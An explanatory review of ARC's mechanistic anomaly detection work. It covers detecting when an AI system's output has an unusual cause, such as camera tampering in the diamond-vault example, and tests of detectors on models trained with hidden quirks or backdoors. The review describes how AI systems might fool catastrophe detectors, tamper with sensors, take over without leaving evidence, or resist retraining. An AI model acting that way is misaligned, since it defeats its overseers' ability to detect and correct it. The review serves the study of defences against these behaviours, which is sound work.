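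ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result described above for networks with random weights to part of the "base case" of a proof by induction. The next step would be to show how to update the explanation as training changes the weights. In 2025, ARC reported partial progress on this for two-layer networks with a very wide hidden layer, where only the second layer is trained.

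Results on small language models have been less encouraging. In *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC reports experiments on transformers with one to four layers. Methods that used the models' internals estimated the probability of rare outputs better than plain random sampling did, but the most sophisticated methods that ignored the internals did better still.

### Where anomaly detection now stands

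ARC has mostly set aside anomaly detection, which still lacks a well-defined conjecture, while it works on explaining why models achieve a low loss. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026), who has returned as executive director, writes that he still believes explanations would help developers base training on the causes of what they observe. But he has not spent much time on this recently, because he expects the real bottleneck to be finding explanations at all.

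He describes ARC's programme as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which for a neural network means training the network. He gives this less than even odds. He says that explaining even AlgZoo, a set of very small trained networks, would be a huge milestone. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

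ARC does still have a use for anomaly detection. Its plan is to train a model, M, so that a catastrophe detector, C, rarely raises an alarm, but a model more capable than C might learn to fool it. ARC would therefore build a second detector, A, which outputs 1 when C has stayed silent for an unusual reason, and train the model to keep both quiet by minimising the average of

max{C(M(x)), A(x)}.

This requires a C that the model can fool only by thinking deliberately about how to fool it. A would not define deliberate thought, but C's designer would need some reason to believe that nothing less could fool C.

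In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano suggests that developers might get some of the way without anomaly detection by using an estimator to predict how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident. The estimate should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over, even though the word "trying" appears nowhere in the system. But it would not rise if the model could take over without leaving anything for an investigation to find. To catch that kind of takeover, he says, ARC would have to refer to the causes of what people observe as well as to the observations, which is the problem it started with in the vault example.

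## Checking whether a new output has the usual reason

Suppose the developers have found an explanation, π, of why the diamond so often appears on camera in the trusted set. The best explanation may include a little tampering among its mechanisms, with nothing to mark it as bad, so checking whether π accounts for a new prediction is not enough. ARC's 2022 outline therefore proposes treating any mechanism as suspect if the trusted behaviour can be explained almost as well without it.

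### The test

The simplest version assumes that the diamond can appear safe for N separate reasons, only one of which applies at a time. Their probabilities on the trusted set are p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a number ε that is larger than the combined share of all the bad reasons.
2. Call a set of reasons S "plausibly good" if it explains at least 1 − ε of the trusted behaviour, so that the probabilities in S add up to at least (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N).
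3. When the model predicts a diamond on a new input, work out how much of the prediction each plausibly good set explains, and take the smallest figure.
4. If that figure is low, flag the output.

The developers believe the bad reasons make up at most ε of the behaviour, but they don't know which reasons are bad. Each plausibly good set is a guess at the complete list of good reasons, and the detector uses whichever guess makes the new output look worst.

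If ε is large enough, the true list of good reasons is one of the plausibly good sets. That list explains none of a prediction due entirely to tampering, so the smallest figure across the sets is zero and the detector raises a flag. Nobody has to specify which reasons are good. The method also works for a reason that never operated on the trusted set, since leaving it out doesn't reduce how much of the behavior on that set is explained.

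A real model's mechanisms overlap and interact, so ARC replaces sets of reasons with sub-explanations, which keep some of the mechanisms in π and drop the rest. A sub-explanation is plausibly good if it still explains 1 − ε of the trusted behaviour. Xu described a version to Filan in which it must explain 99.9 per cent of the variance. He said a new output should arouse suspicion if dropping some mechanism makes the explanation of the training behaviour only one part in a thousand worse but removes the whole explanation of that output.

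ε limits how much the dropped mechanisms can have contributed, in total, on the trusted set. Within that limit, the detector tries to leave as much of the new output unexplained as possible. With 300 mechanisms, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. If the contributions add up, a good shortcut is to start by dropping the mechanisms that matter most to the new output relative to how much they contributed on the trusted set.

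Nobody has built this detector. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, by a former ARC researcher, reports that ARC had nothing close to a working algorithm for learning what is normal from examples. Heuristic arguments explain averages, so one missing piece is a general way to calculate how much of a single output a sub-explanation accounts for. In 2022 this problem took up about a third of ARC's research. The team was focusing on planted backdoors, in the special case where covariance propagation correctly predicts the variance of the model's output on its training set.

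### Choosing ε

Suppose the diamond appears on camera for four reasons. Usually nobody tries to steal it, or the lock stops the thief. Rarely, a guard walks in on the thief, and even more rarely, someone tampers with the camera. The table gives each reason's share of the trusted behaviour and what the detector does with a new output due to that reason alone.

| Reason | Share | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.0003 |
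|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 0.60 | accept | accept | accept |
| The lock stops the thief | 0.399 | accept | accept | accept |
| A guard walks in | 0.0006 | flag | accept | accept |
| Camera tampering | 0.0004 | flag | flag | accept |

With ε = 0.001, a plausibly good set must explain at least 0.999 of the behaviour. The first two reasons together explain exactly 0.999, so the detector can drop the other two, and it flags both the guard and the tampering.

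With ε = 0.0005, the requirement rises to 0.9995. Dropping only tampering leaves 0.9996, which still meets the requirement, but dropping only the guard leaves 0.9994, which falls short. Every plausibly good set now includes the guard, and the detector flags only tampering.

In the last column, the developers underestimate tampering. With ε = 0.0003, a set must explain 0.9997, so the detector can no longer leave tampering out of the set, and it accepts the doctored picture.

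Only values of ε between 0.0004 and 0.0006 give the right answer for all four reasons. Developers who knew both shares could pick a value in this range, but they would have to know which mechanism was tampering, and then they would have little need for the test. In practice they would have to estimate an upper limit on tampering, set ε somewhat above it, and accept some false alarms.

If the shares were reversed, with tampering at 0.0006 and the guard at 0.0004, any budget ε large enough to drop tampering could also drop the guard. In this simple setting, the test flags an output exactly when its reason has a share of ε or less. It measures how rare a mechanism is, and the developers assume that bad mechanisms are rare.

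An output can also have more than one cause. Suppose the lock accounts for 70 per cent of a prediction and tampering for 30 per cent. If the detector can drop tampering but not the lock, the smallest figure in step 3 is 0.7. The outline gives no cut-off for when this figure is too low.

### Why the detector must not pick and choose cases

The test is useless without limits on what counts as a sub-explanation. ARC wants choosing a sub-explanation to be like picking terms from a sum, not like training a classifier that can arbitrarily sort individual cases into good and bad.

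In the earlier model with three inputs, the output AB is a sum of four terms, and only X² contributes to the trusted average of 1. When an output of 9 comes from UV, the detector can drop UV without changing that average, so it flags the output. When the 9 comes from X², as it does if X = 3 and the other inputs are 0, the detector would have to drop X² everywhere. That would reduce the trusted average to 0, so the detector accepts the output.

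Suppose a sub-explanation can be any rule, such as "count X² unless X is between 2.999 and 3.001". If X is normally distributed, this exception reduces the trusted average by only about 0.00008, well within a budget of 0.001. But the rule explains none of the output when X = 3, so the detector flags an ordinary case. Someone could write a similar exception for any input, so the detector would flag everything.

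Because the test takes the minimum, the danger comes from a sub-explanation that fails to explain a given case. Christiano's outline describes the reverse, a classifier that can always find a plausibly good reason that explains the case. His later comments on ARC's outline fit the first reading, since he says ARC must limit the number of sub-explanations to avoid false alarms.

In the version with separate reasons, each plausibly good set fails to explain at most a fraction ε of ordinary outputs. If there are K such sets from which the detector can drop nothing more without exceeding ε, it flags at most K × ε of ordinary outputs. With ten sets and an ε of one in a million, that is at most one flag per 100,000 ordinary outputs. A classifier that can make an exception for any input has at least as many sub-explanations as there are inputs, so the limit on flags becomes useless. Christiano would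 ideally have the test consider every possible explanation of the trusted behaviour, including those that are not part of a single π, but only if this did not create false alarms.

The backdoor game has a similar limit. Christiano and colleagues prove it by taking a set of inputs on which the allowed functions can give every possible pattern of answers. Suppose the set has 100 equally likely inputs. Roughly speaking, the attacker chooses a pattern at random and then reverses the answer on the trigger. The new pattern is as random as the old one, so the defender can only guess, even with unlimited computing time. The defender therefore can't detect a backdoor that affects one input in 100 in this setting. Detection requires either a much rarer backdoor or a less flexible class of functions, just as the ε test needs a limited choice of sub-explanations.

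Even picking terms from a sum can go wrong if some of them are negative. *MAD Agenda*, a set of personal research notes, lists a related problem with causal scrubbing. An explanation can leave out one part that promotes a behaviour and another that suppresses it, and the two omissions can cancel. Suppose three mechanisms contribute 1, 0.3 and −0.3 to the trusted average. The detector can drop the last two and still account for the whole average. It may then flag a harmless output that depends on the second mechanism, even though that mechanism was active throughout the trusted set.

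### A billion harmless reasons

Christiano gives an extreme example of false alarms. Suppose ε is one in a billion, and the diamond's steady appearance is due to a billion equally common mechanisms, perhaps different kinds of object permanence. On a new input, the diamond appears safe because of one of these mechanisms. The detector can drop that mechanism and still explain all but a billionth of the trusted behaviour, so it cannot distinguish the mechanism from tampering.

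The same is true of the other mechanisms, so the detector would flag every output that depends on just one of them. In terms of the calculation above, K is a billion and ε is a billionth, so the limit on the false alarm rate is 100 per cent. Christiano still expects false alarms in familiar situations to be mild and manageable, and suggests two remedies.

The first is a smaller ε, which requires a cleaner trusted set and better evidence that it is clean. If people properly check n random examples from the set and find no tampering, they can be 95 per cent confident that less than about 3/n of the set involves tampering. To justify an ε of one in a billion this way, they would need to check about three billion examples. They might need far fewer if they had other grounds for ruling out tampering, such as knowing that nobody could have reached the cameras.

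The second is to ask the AI system for a range of plans that keep the diamond safe for roughly the usual mix of reasons. The detector could then judge the plans together. If the plans were spread evenly over the billion mechanisms, dropping any one mechanism would leave almost all the plans explained, whereas if they all relied on tampering, dropping that mechanism would leave none explained. But the system would be less free to concentrate on whichever plan worked best.

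### False alarms on familiar data

Xu separates new inputs that come from the same distribution as the trusted examples from unfamiliar situations, which are harder and are covered in the next section. For familiar data, he considers listing every mechanism that operated on the trusted set and flagging any other, which is a simpler rule than the ε test.

Suppose an AI system would do something disastrous one time in a billion. A million trusted examples would almost certainly not include it, so its mechanism would not be on the list, and the detector would flag it the first time it appeared. A harmless mechanism that operated much more often than one time in a million would probably already be on the list. Xu told Filan that the false alarm rate would therefore be about one in a million, and that developers could reduce it by collecting more examples.

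His estimate holds if only a few harmless mechanisms are that rare. If a mechanism operates with probability p, the chance that it is absent from n examples and then appears on the next input is

p(1 − p)ⁿ.

This is greatest when p is about 1/n, at roughly 0.37/n. With a million examples, each harmless mechanism adds at most about 0.37 false alarms per million outputs. But 10,000 mechanisms that each operated once per million outputs would together produce a false alarm on about 0.37 per cent of outputs. In Christiano's example with a billion mechanisms, a million examples could reveal at most a thousandth of them, and the detector would flag at least 99.9 per cent of new outputs.

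The rate therefore depends on how finely the developers divide the model's computation into mechanisms. Filan raised this with the example of an AI journalist reporting a coup that its leader calls off after 24 hours, an event unlike anything in the first million samples. Xu answered that almost every input is new in some way because the world is so varied, and that models cope by applying general methods. If the system still describes what its camera footage shows, it is using a familiar mechanism. If it starts inventing the story, or conceals the coup out of loyalty to one side, the detector should flag the change.

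Filan was sceptical because a description broad enough to count every new problem as normal might also cover a system that always waits until it can take over. Dividing the computation less finely reduces false alarms, but also makes a dangerous change more likely to count as normal.

Even if false alarms are very rare, they could still far outnumber real ones. Suppose a system makes a million decisions a day, false alarms occur once in a million decisions, and real disasters once in a billion. Reviewers would get about one false alarm a day and one real alarm roughly every three years. They would have time to investigate each alarm thoroughly, but they would have to stay careful through about a thousand false alarms for each real one.

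None of these figures applies directly to a program that searches for plans, because it looks through many plans for one that scores well rather than drawing them at random from the trusted distribution. If tampering is easy, the program may propose it far more often than people saw it before. Any kind of tampering that the detector misses could then turn up repeatedly.

### What happens after a flag

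For a planning program, the simplest response is to discard the flagged plan and try another. ARC would choose only among plans for which the diamond appears safe and could not plausibly appear safe for a bad reason. A false alarm then rules out one plan, which matters little if there are plenty of others.

When a model acts directly, each action has to be held back until the test is finished. The former ARC researcher describes the aim as detecting the anomaly and blocking the action. A slow detector would either delay all of the model's actions or detect an anomaly too late to block the action.

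People would then investigate. In the procedure Xu described, if they find that the flagged mechanism is harmless, they add it to the approved list and let the system continue. If they find that the system has done something terrible, they take it offline and train it on that case with a negative reward.

Approving a mechanism could also make the exact choice of ε matter less. In the example with four reasons, reviewers might investigate the first flag caused by the guard and decide that the guard is a good way to protect the diamond. The developers could then require every sub-explanation to include that mechanism. From then on, the detector would flag only tampering, even with ε = 0.001.

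Approving a flagged mechanism takes more understanding than flagging it. The reviewer has to decide whether the mechanism will also be harmless in future cases, and one acceptable output is weak evidence of that. If the reviewer looks only at the camera picture, tampering will seem fine. If the reviewer then approves it by mistake, the detector will stop flagging it.

Retraining has its own risks. The 2026 overview from the Alignment Research Center includes training against flags for deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in an unintended way. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano warns that penalising bad behaviour can produce a model that still seeks reward but tries harder to avoid the penalty. If developers respond to each problem by regaining control and retraining, such a model has a reason to prevent them from doing so or from detecting the problem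 at all. He is writing about behavioural penalties in general, and a detector that examined mechanisms might be harder to fool. Developers would still need to know whether retraining had removed the bad mechanism or changed it into one that the detector does not flag.

Xu's procedure also assumes that the world is not changing too fast, that the system mostly does normal things, and that people can take as long as they need over anything abnormal. People may not have that time if the system is defending them against an attack, because switching it off could let the attack succeed. *MAD Agenda* raises the same concern about any AI system that people rely on for something important. Developers would need a safe replacement ready before an output was flagged, such as a weaker system they already trusted or a way for people to take over.

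In other cases there is time to investigate, but nobody can tell whether the output is harmful. Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* that even researchers optimistic about monitoring expect it to fail at some point, when people relying on untrusted advice cannot recognise malicious behaviour even after someone points it out. If the advice comes from other AI systems, people may not know whether those systems have found a real threat or are raising a false alarm. They could still block the flagged output, but they would have no reliable label for retraining.

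## Telling harmful novelty from harmless novelty

The false alarms discussed so far come from rare mechanisms in familiar situations. Unfamiliar situations are harder, because an AI system may have to do something it has never done before. A detector that flags every new mechanism would then block the help people want.

### Good actions that look anomalous

ARC illustrates the problem by imagining a first robbery. Nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted examples, but the model understands how to stop a thief. When a robber arrives, the planning program proposes a clever defence. The model predicts that the diamond will stay on camera, as it always has, but until now it stayed there because nobody tried to take it.

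The ε test treats this defence the same way as camera tampering. Neither contributed anything on the trusted set, so the detector can drop either one and still explain all of the trusted behaviour. In the earlier guard example, a smaller ε prevented the false alarm because the guard had caught a few thieves on the trusted set. No value of ε will prevent it here, because the defence contributed nothing on that set.

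Vaniver, commenting on ARC's 2022 outline, argued that the important cases typically have no precedent. People want advanced AI systems to solve unsolved problems, such as finding a safe cure for a cancer that nobody can yet treat. There are no earlier cures to compare a new drug with, so nobody can check whether it works for the usual reason.

The former ARC researcher gives a more extravagant case in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. A robber sends a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond. The AI system builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's, and the diamond drops back into place before it leaves the vault. He doubts that any definition of "the usual reason" would include this battle but exclude tampering.

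According to him, the rest of ARC agreed that a detector based only on trusted examples would raise false alarms in cases like this one, but he and his colleagues disagreed about how strange a case had to be to trigger one. He expected an alarm whenever a robber brought a slightly different type of drill, while they thought it would take something more outlandish. He was not sure this was a real disagreement, because nobody had an algorithm whose behaviour they could discuss.

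Xu's standard example is a meteor heading for Earth. People want the AI system to do whatever it takes to deflect the meteor, even if that means doing something unprecedented. But a treacherous system might use the distraction to start a rebellion. Both responses are new, so novelty alone cannot distinguish the harmful one from the harmless one.

ARC had several reasons for continuing despite this problem. A system restricted to familiar mechanisms could still do things beyond human ability and reduce some serious risks. For deceptive alignment, it might be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation and have people supervise what the system does there. Christiano also told Vaniver that he doubted anyone could say much about unfamiliar situations before solving the simpler problem. He was more confident in that order of work than in the solution ARC had sketched.

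### The usual reason and any reason

That solution starts by dividing the explanation of how a diamond comes to appear on camera into two parts. In the first, something keeps the diamond safe, such as a lock, a wall or the absence of thieves. In the second, light from the diamond reaches the camera and produces a picture. Xu told Filan that people want the second part to happen for the usual reason but will accept any reason for the first, even that the system beat the devil at chess.

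Christiano answered Vaniver in the same way. The patient should appear healthy on camera for the usual reason, which is that the patient is healthy and the camera works. The patient's health can have an unusual cause, such as a new drug.

The difficulty is telling a detector where the first part ends and the second begins. ARC thinks this is impossible with a single camera. The camera's picture results from a long chain of causes. "The diamond is safe" is one link in that chain, and nothing distinguishes it from the links before and after.

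A second sensor can help locate the right link. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate that measures its weight. If the diamond is safe, the camera and the plate both give the right reading. One can trace the causes of each reading backwards until the two chains meet. The chains meet at "the diamond is safe" whether nobody came to steal the diamond or a new defence stopped the thief. But if a robber tampers with the camera and separately puts a weight on the plate, the chains do not meet there.

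### Two sensors with a shared cause

Xu describes a case in which a diamond is present half the time, so each sensor is on half the time. If the sensors were independent, both would be on together in

0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent

of cases. In fact both are on in 50 per cent of cases, because the diamond switches on both. The detector has to ask whether the sensors agree on a new input for the reason that explains this extra 25 per cent.

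Real sensors also go wrong. Suppose each sensor has a fault that switches it on in one case in a hundred, independently of the diamond and the other sensor. Each sensor is then on in 50.5 per cent of cases, and both are on in 50.005 per cent. The extra 0.005 per cent comes from cases with no diamond where both faults occur.

| What the explanation includes | How often it predicts both sensors on |
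|---|---|
| The diamond and the coinciding faults | 50.005% |
| The diamond, but not the coinciding faults | 50% |
| No shared cause, only how often each sensor is on | 25.5% |

If a sub-explanation must account for 99.9 per cent of the trusted behaviour, the detector may leave out the coinciding faults, because doing so loses only one part in 10,000 of that behaviour. It must keep the diamond's effect on both sensors, because leaving that out would lose about half.

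An AI system that tampers with both sensors in effect produces both faults at once. The detector can therefore use a sub-explanation that covers each reading separately but not the two occurring together. Filan asked whether he had misheard, since it seemed to follow trivially that if each sensor is on, both are on. Xu agreed that it sounded absurd, but said the explanation only has to include the connections needed to account for the trusted behaviour, not every obvious deduction.

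The earlier model with three inputs, which outputs AB, shows how this could work. X can represent the diamond, U and V separate faults, and A = X + U and B = X + V the sensor readings. When X = 0 and U = V = 3, each fault produces one reading, but the output comes from the UV term in the expansion of AB, which the detector can drop.

ARC's procedure adds one requirement to the ε test:

1. Consider the sub-explanations that account for at least 1 − ε of "both sensors are on" across the trusted set.
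2. Keep only those that also explain, on the new input, why the first sensor is on and why the second sensor is on.
3. Among these, find the one that explains the least of both sensors being on together.
4. Flag the output if that amount is low.

The second step lets the detector accept a new defence by requiring it to keep whatever saved the diamond. Without this step, the detector could drop the link from the defence to the diamond's safety, which would leave both readings unexplained and cause it to flag the output.

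### The five levers

Xu illustrates the procedure with an example involving five levers. The first three build a wall, the fourth and fifth each switch on one sensor, and each lever costs a dollar. A robber is coming, which never happened in the trusted set.

| Link in the explanation | Can the detector drop it? |
|---|---|
| Diamond safe → both sensors on together | No, because it explains the trusted cases |
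| Wall → diamond safe | No, if nothing else explains the readings |
| Fourth lever → first sensor | No, if nothing else explains that reading |
| Fifth lever → second sensor | No, if nothing else explains that reading |
| Fourth and fifth levers → both sensors on together | Yes, because the trusted cases do not need it |

Suppose the plan is to build the wall. The detector's explanation of the readings must include the wall, since nothing else accounts for them, and the wall makes the diamond safe. The explanation must also include the link from a safe diamond to both sensors being on. It therefore implies that both are on, so the detector raises no flag.

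If the plan is to pull the last two levers, the detector must include the effect of each lever on that lever's sensor. But it can drop the link between the two levers and the agreement of the sensors, which leaves the agreement unexplained, so the detector flags the plan.

There are 32 ways to set the levers, and 11 of them turn on both sensors. Seven of those leave the wall unfinished, and the detector flags them all. It also raises a harmless false alarm on the plan that pulls all five levers, because the last two can turn on both sensors without the wall. The detector accepts the remaining three plans, all of which build the wall, and the cheapest costs three dollars.

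ARC proposes a similar problem in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch between live and dead according to simple rules. Two sensors each monitor one cell. A glider is a small pattern that travels diagonally across the grid. In the trusted examples, whenever the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, it is because a single glider passed through both. Two separate gliders could produce the same readings by coincidence. A successful detector would reject that coincidence but accept a plan that clears debris and then sends one glider past both sensors. Clearing the debris might be new, but a single glider would still cause both readings.

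### Where the explanation is divided

In the lever example, the explanation contains a step called "diamond safe". A trained network may not have such a step, and the result can depend on whether it does.

To see why, let X in the three-input model be the sum of P, which keeps the diamond safe when nobody tries to steal it, and W, the effect of a wall. On the trusted set W is always 0. On the new input there is a robber and a wall, so P = 0 and W = 3, and both faults are 0. If the explanation treats X as a single step, the output of 9 comes from X², which the detector must keep. But X² can also be written as

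P² + 2PW + W².

In that form the whole 9 comes from W², which contributed nothing on the trusted set, so the detector can drop W² and flag the wall. Only the way the explanation is divided into parts has changed; the model and the wall are the same.

The method therefore works only if the model infers something like "the diamond is safe" before it predicts the sensors, and the explanation represents this inference as a single step. ARC said in 2022 that success would depend on the details of its explanations, and that it had mostly set this part aside until it knew them. The approach looked plausible for simple explanations like those cumulant propagation produces.

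Filan suggested another way to divide the explanation, for an AI system so capable that whatever it tries to do usually happens. If such a system wanted both sensors to show a diamond, that desire would predict both readings and be a shared cause of the tampering. Xu replied that an explanation has to be more detailed than this. Wanting a result does not bring it about, so the explanation must still describe how the system manipulated each sensor, and the detector can drop the connection between those two parts.

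Filan pressed the point, because when a sufficiently capable system wants a result, that is good evidence the result will happen. He suggested that one might rule this cause out if it had not operated on the trusted set. But if the system had always been trying to make the sensors show a diamond, the same motive would have been present in the trusted cases. Xu conceded that there was a compelling sense in which "the AI wanted it, so it happened" is a valid argument, and called the matter confusing. A later section covers the related case in which the system hires people, or builds another AI system, to do the tampering.

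### Half-finished tampering

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* describes a later proposal, which its author believes grew out of the two-sensor method. The proposal relies on the fact that half-finished tampering can make the sensors disagree. If the system has doctored only one camera, that camera shows a diamond while the other shows an empty stand. If a half-finished defence fails to protect the diamond, both cameras show the empty stand.

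Suppose a predictor can forecast what the cameras would show if the system carried out only some of its planned actions. Developers could delete actions from the plan and check whether the predictor forecasts conflicting footage from the cameras for any shorter version. If it does, they would treat the full plan as tampering.

This works well for the five levers, and nobody has to know what they do. The plan that builds the wall has eight versions, including the full plan and doing nothing. One turns on both sensors and the other seven turn on neither. The plan that pulls the last two levers has four versions, and two of them turn on just one sensor.

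The former ARC researcher thinks the idea is clever and may sometimes be useful, but he has several objections. The most important is that nobody knows how to carry it out. If the system wrote its plans in English, developers could simply delete sentences, but ARC assumes that the plan may be in a form no person can read. He expects people could still make crude deletions, or add random noise to the model's activations, and look for signs of tampering. He supports such experiments but doesn't see how they depend on ARC's heuristic arguments, which were supposed to provide a principled way to choose what to delete.

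He admits that he may have misunderstood the proposal, and that ARC may have meant to delete parts of the explanation for why a plan works, not the actions themselves. But then he doesn't know what should happen when the deleted part is a general fact, such as the constancy of gravity, that honest defences also rely on. The two-sensor procedure suggests an answer, since it has to keep any fact needed to explain the individual readings. It is still unknown whether a real explanation would separate such facts from the agreement between the sensors.

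Another objection is that the number of versions to check doubles with every action in the plan. A plan with 50 actions has about a million billion versions. He is not very worried about this, because he thinks some efficient search would probably work. That seems reasonable if tampering is simple. Suppose there are two cameras, doctoring each takes one action, and developers delete each action with probability one half in each trial. Each trial then has an even chance of leaving exactly one camera doctored, so 20 trials would all miss the tampering only about once in a million attempts. But if doctoring each camera takes 20 actions, all necessary, only about one trial in 500,000 leaves exactly one camera doctored. Developers would then need a better way to choose which actions to delete.

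Tampering might also be hard to detect because it is fragile. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* warns that some plans may be so brittle that any small change prevents the tampering entirely. The cameras' readings would then agree in every incomplete version of the plan.

An honest plan could also fail the test. Suppose a robber plans to steal the diamond and doctor both cameras to hide the theft, and the AI system's plan is to lock the vault and protect both cameras. Deleting the lock and one camera's protection from that plan lets the robber take the diamond and doctor the unprotected camera. That camera still shows a diamond, while the protected one shows an empty stand. Because the cameras disagree, the test classes the AI system's honest plan as tampering.

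ARC accepts that this is a weak point and, according to the researcher, had no solution when he wrote in 2025. It also accepted that it would eventually need to handle harmless novelty, though he says its work on anomaly detection still used the older question of whether something happened for an unusual reason. He considers the problem of the honest defender fairly serious, but worries more that nobody has any idea how to implement the proposal. The objection would matter a good deal in practice, since an attacker who can steal the diamond has an obvious reason to interfere with the cameras too.

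### When the system improves the sensors

Both methods assume that the sensors respond to the world as they did on the trusted set. Filan raised a case that challenges this assumption, in which AI systems keep the people watching the cameras healthy or help them notice small problems. He worried that almost any good action might have a similar effect. For example, more reliable electronics would improve the cameras, and anything that helped people think would help them judge what the cameras show.

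The two-sensor method might tolerate some of these changes. Suppose two people watch the cameras and, when all is well, each independently reports this 90 per cent of the time. Both then report it 81 per cent of the time. If better sleep raises each person's rate to 99 per cent, both will report it about 98 per cent of the time. Their reports agree more often, but the usual link can still explain why both said that all was well on any one occasion, because both people are still responding to the same facts.

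Filan also imagined the system helping the watchers talk to each other. This could make them more accurate, but the second watcher might then report that all is well only because the first one did. The detector may flag this new reason for their reports to agree. Designers could not simply make the detector ignore it, because a system that misled one watcher and let the mistake spread to the other would make the reports agree for the same reason.

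Xu was not sure how to handle such cases, beyond having people design the sensors. When Filan asked whether people would let the system go ahead despite a flag, Xu returned to the procedure he had suggested for adding a sixth camera, in which people change a few sensors at a time and collect a new trusted set.

### New means and new results

If the two-sensor method worked, it could allow new ways of achieving familiar results. The system could win a chess game, destroy a swarm of nanobots or invent a drug, as long as the diamond or the patient affected the sensors in the usual way. The trusted set would need to contain safe diamonds and healthy patients, but not every way of keeping them safe or healthy.

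Mechanistic anomaly detection would help much less with new kinds of results. Vaniver accepted that there might be a usual reason for a patient to look healthy, but doubted that the same approach would work for the design of a Dyson sphere, a structure that surrounds a star to collect its energy. Nobody has seen a working Dyson sphere, so there is no usual reason for one to look right. People could perhaps check familiar consequences, such as whether power reaches an ordinary meter in the usual way, but this would leave most of the design unexamined.

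The method also allows a system to reach a familiar result by harmful means. If people accept any reason for the diamond remaining safe, they also accept a defence that injures everyone near the vault. A system could keep patients healthy by locking them indoors. To catch this, developers would need to measure injury and confinement too, with at least two sensors for each.

In the meteor example, the method could tell apart a shield that saves people and a rebellion that kills them and fakes their heartbeats. It might not detect a rebellion that has begun but not yet harmed anyone. The predictor in ARC's vault covers only the next hour, during which everyone could still appear alive because they are alive. Developers could also test the system's reasons for choosing its plan to detect treachery, but then an honest plan to deflect the meteor might set off the alarm again. ARC's fallback for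 deceptive alignment is for people to supervise every unfamiliar situation, and here that would have to work before the meteor arrived.

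## Trying detectors on models with known hidden behaviour

Nobody has built the detector ARC had in mind, but researchers have tested simpler ones. Most compare a model's activations on a new input with its activations on trusted examples. To check a detector's results, researchers need to know which outputs had an unusual cause. Nobody knows this for an ordinary model, and Keenan and colleagues point out that there is no reliable way to obtain models that spontaneously reason deceptively.

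Experimenters train the hidden behaviour into a model themselves. For example, they might train it to answer questions correctly unless the prompt contains a certain name, in which case it follows a faulty rule. They train the detector only on prompts without the name, then give it both kinds of prompt and check which ones it flags.

### Measuring a detector

Most of these studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). A detector gives each input an anomaly score, and the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

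Suppose two anomalous inputs score 3 and 5, and three normal inputs score 1, 2 and 4. The anomalous input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one anomalous and one normal input, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

The measure is convenient because it doesn't require choosing a score threshold for raising a flag, but anyone who used the detector would have to choose one.

### Tampered measurements

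*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, 2023) turns the vault problem into a set of tests. The test closest to the original problem uses short computer programs. A list called a vault starts with a diamond in it, and a protector and a robber each run a few lines of code. Three measurements follow: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one program the robber removes the diamond, but all three measurements still look right because a rock left in the vault is as hard as a diamond and the protector has rewritten the code behind the other two measurements.

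The researchers trained a language model with 350 million parameters to predict the measurements. The trusted set had 5,000 programs, built from simple actions that never lead to tampering. Another 20,000 programs were not labelled for whether the diamond was still there. In 40 per cent of these, all the measurements were positive and the diamond was safe; in another 10 per cent, all the measurements were positive but the diamond was gone. The AUROC here is the probability that a case with a real diamond gets a better score than a case with a faked one.

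One of the more successful techniques used failed tampering, much like the previous section's proposal about half-finished tampering. Roger and colleagues trained a probe on the model's activations to recognise cases where the three measurements disagreed, then applied it to cases where all three were positive. They also trained a probe to tell trusted positive cases from untrusted ones, hoping that faked diamonds would look less like the trusted cases than real diamonds did.

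Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the vault programs, but Roger and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how close these techniques came to a classifier trained on the true labels. On a set of stories in which an AI system might trick an auditor about its profits, the probe for failed tampering did best but was far from perfect. Some probes trained on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rate the faked profits as more genuine than the real ones. On computer functions that might pass all their tests and still be wrong, no technique did much better than the baselines.

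In these tests, the experimenters supplied the tampering and the model only predicted its effects. They also left out of the vault test any case where the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have been positive without the diamond. The plan that pulls all five levers in Xu's example is such a case, so the results provide little evidence about false alarms of this kind.

### Alice and Bob

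In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it names Bob. Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so for him 12 + 14 is 36. He thinks a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich, and that a review is favourable if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive ones. The researchers trained eight base models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models.

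The trusted set contained the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice's name on them. For each layer of a model, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict whether Alice would call a statement true. They put the outputs of all these probes into a list, x, and measured how far it lay from the trusted average, μ:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

This is called the Mahalanobis distance. Σ is the covariance matrix of the probe outputs on the trusted set, so a deviation counts for more in directions where those outputs vary little.

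The detector then had to distinguish Bob's answers to the hardest quarter of the questions from Alice's answers to equally hard questions. These questions were harder than those in the trusted set, which reproduces the earlier problem of a trusted set limited to cases that people can check. The best probes averaged an AUROC of 0.95 across the datasets and were nearly perfect on most datasets where the model had clearly learned to answer differently for Bob.

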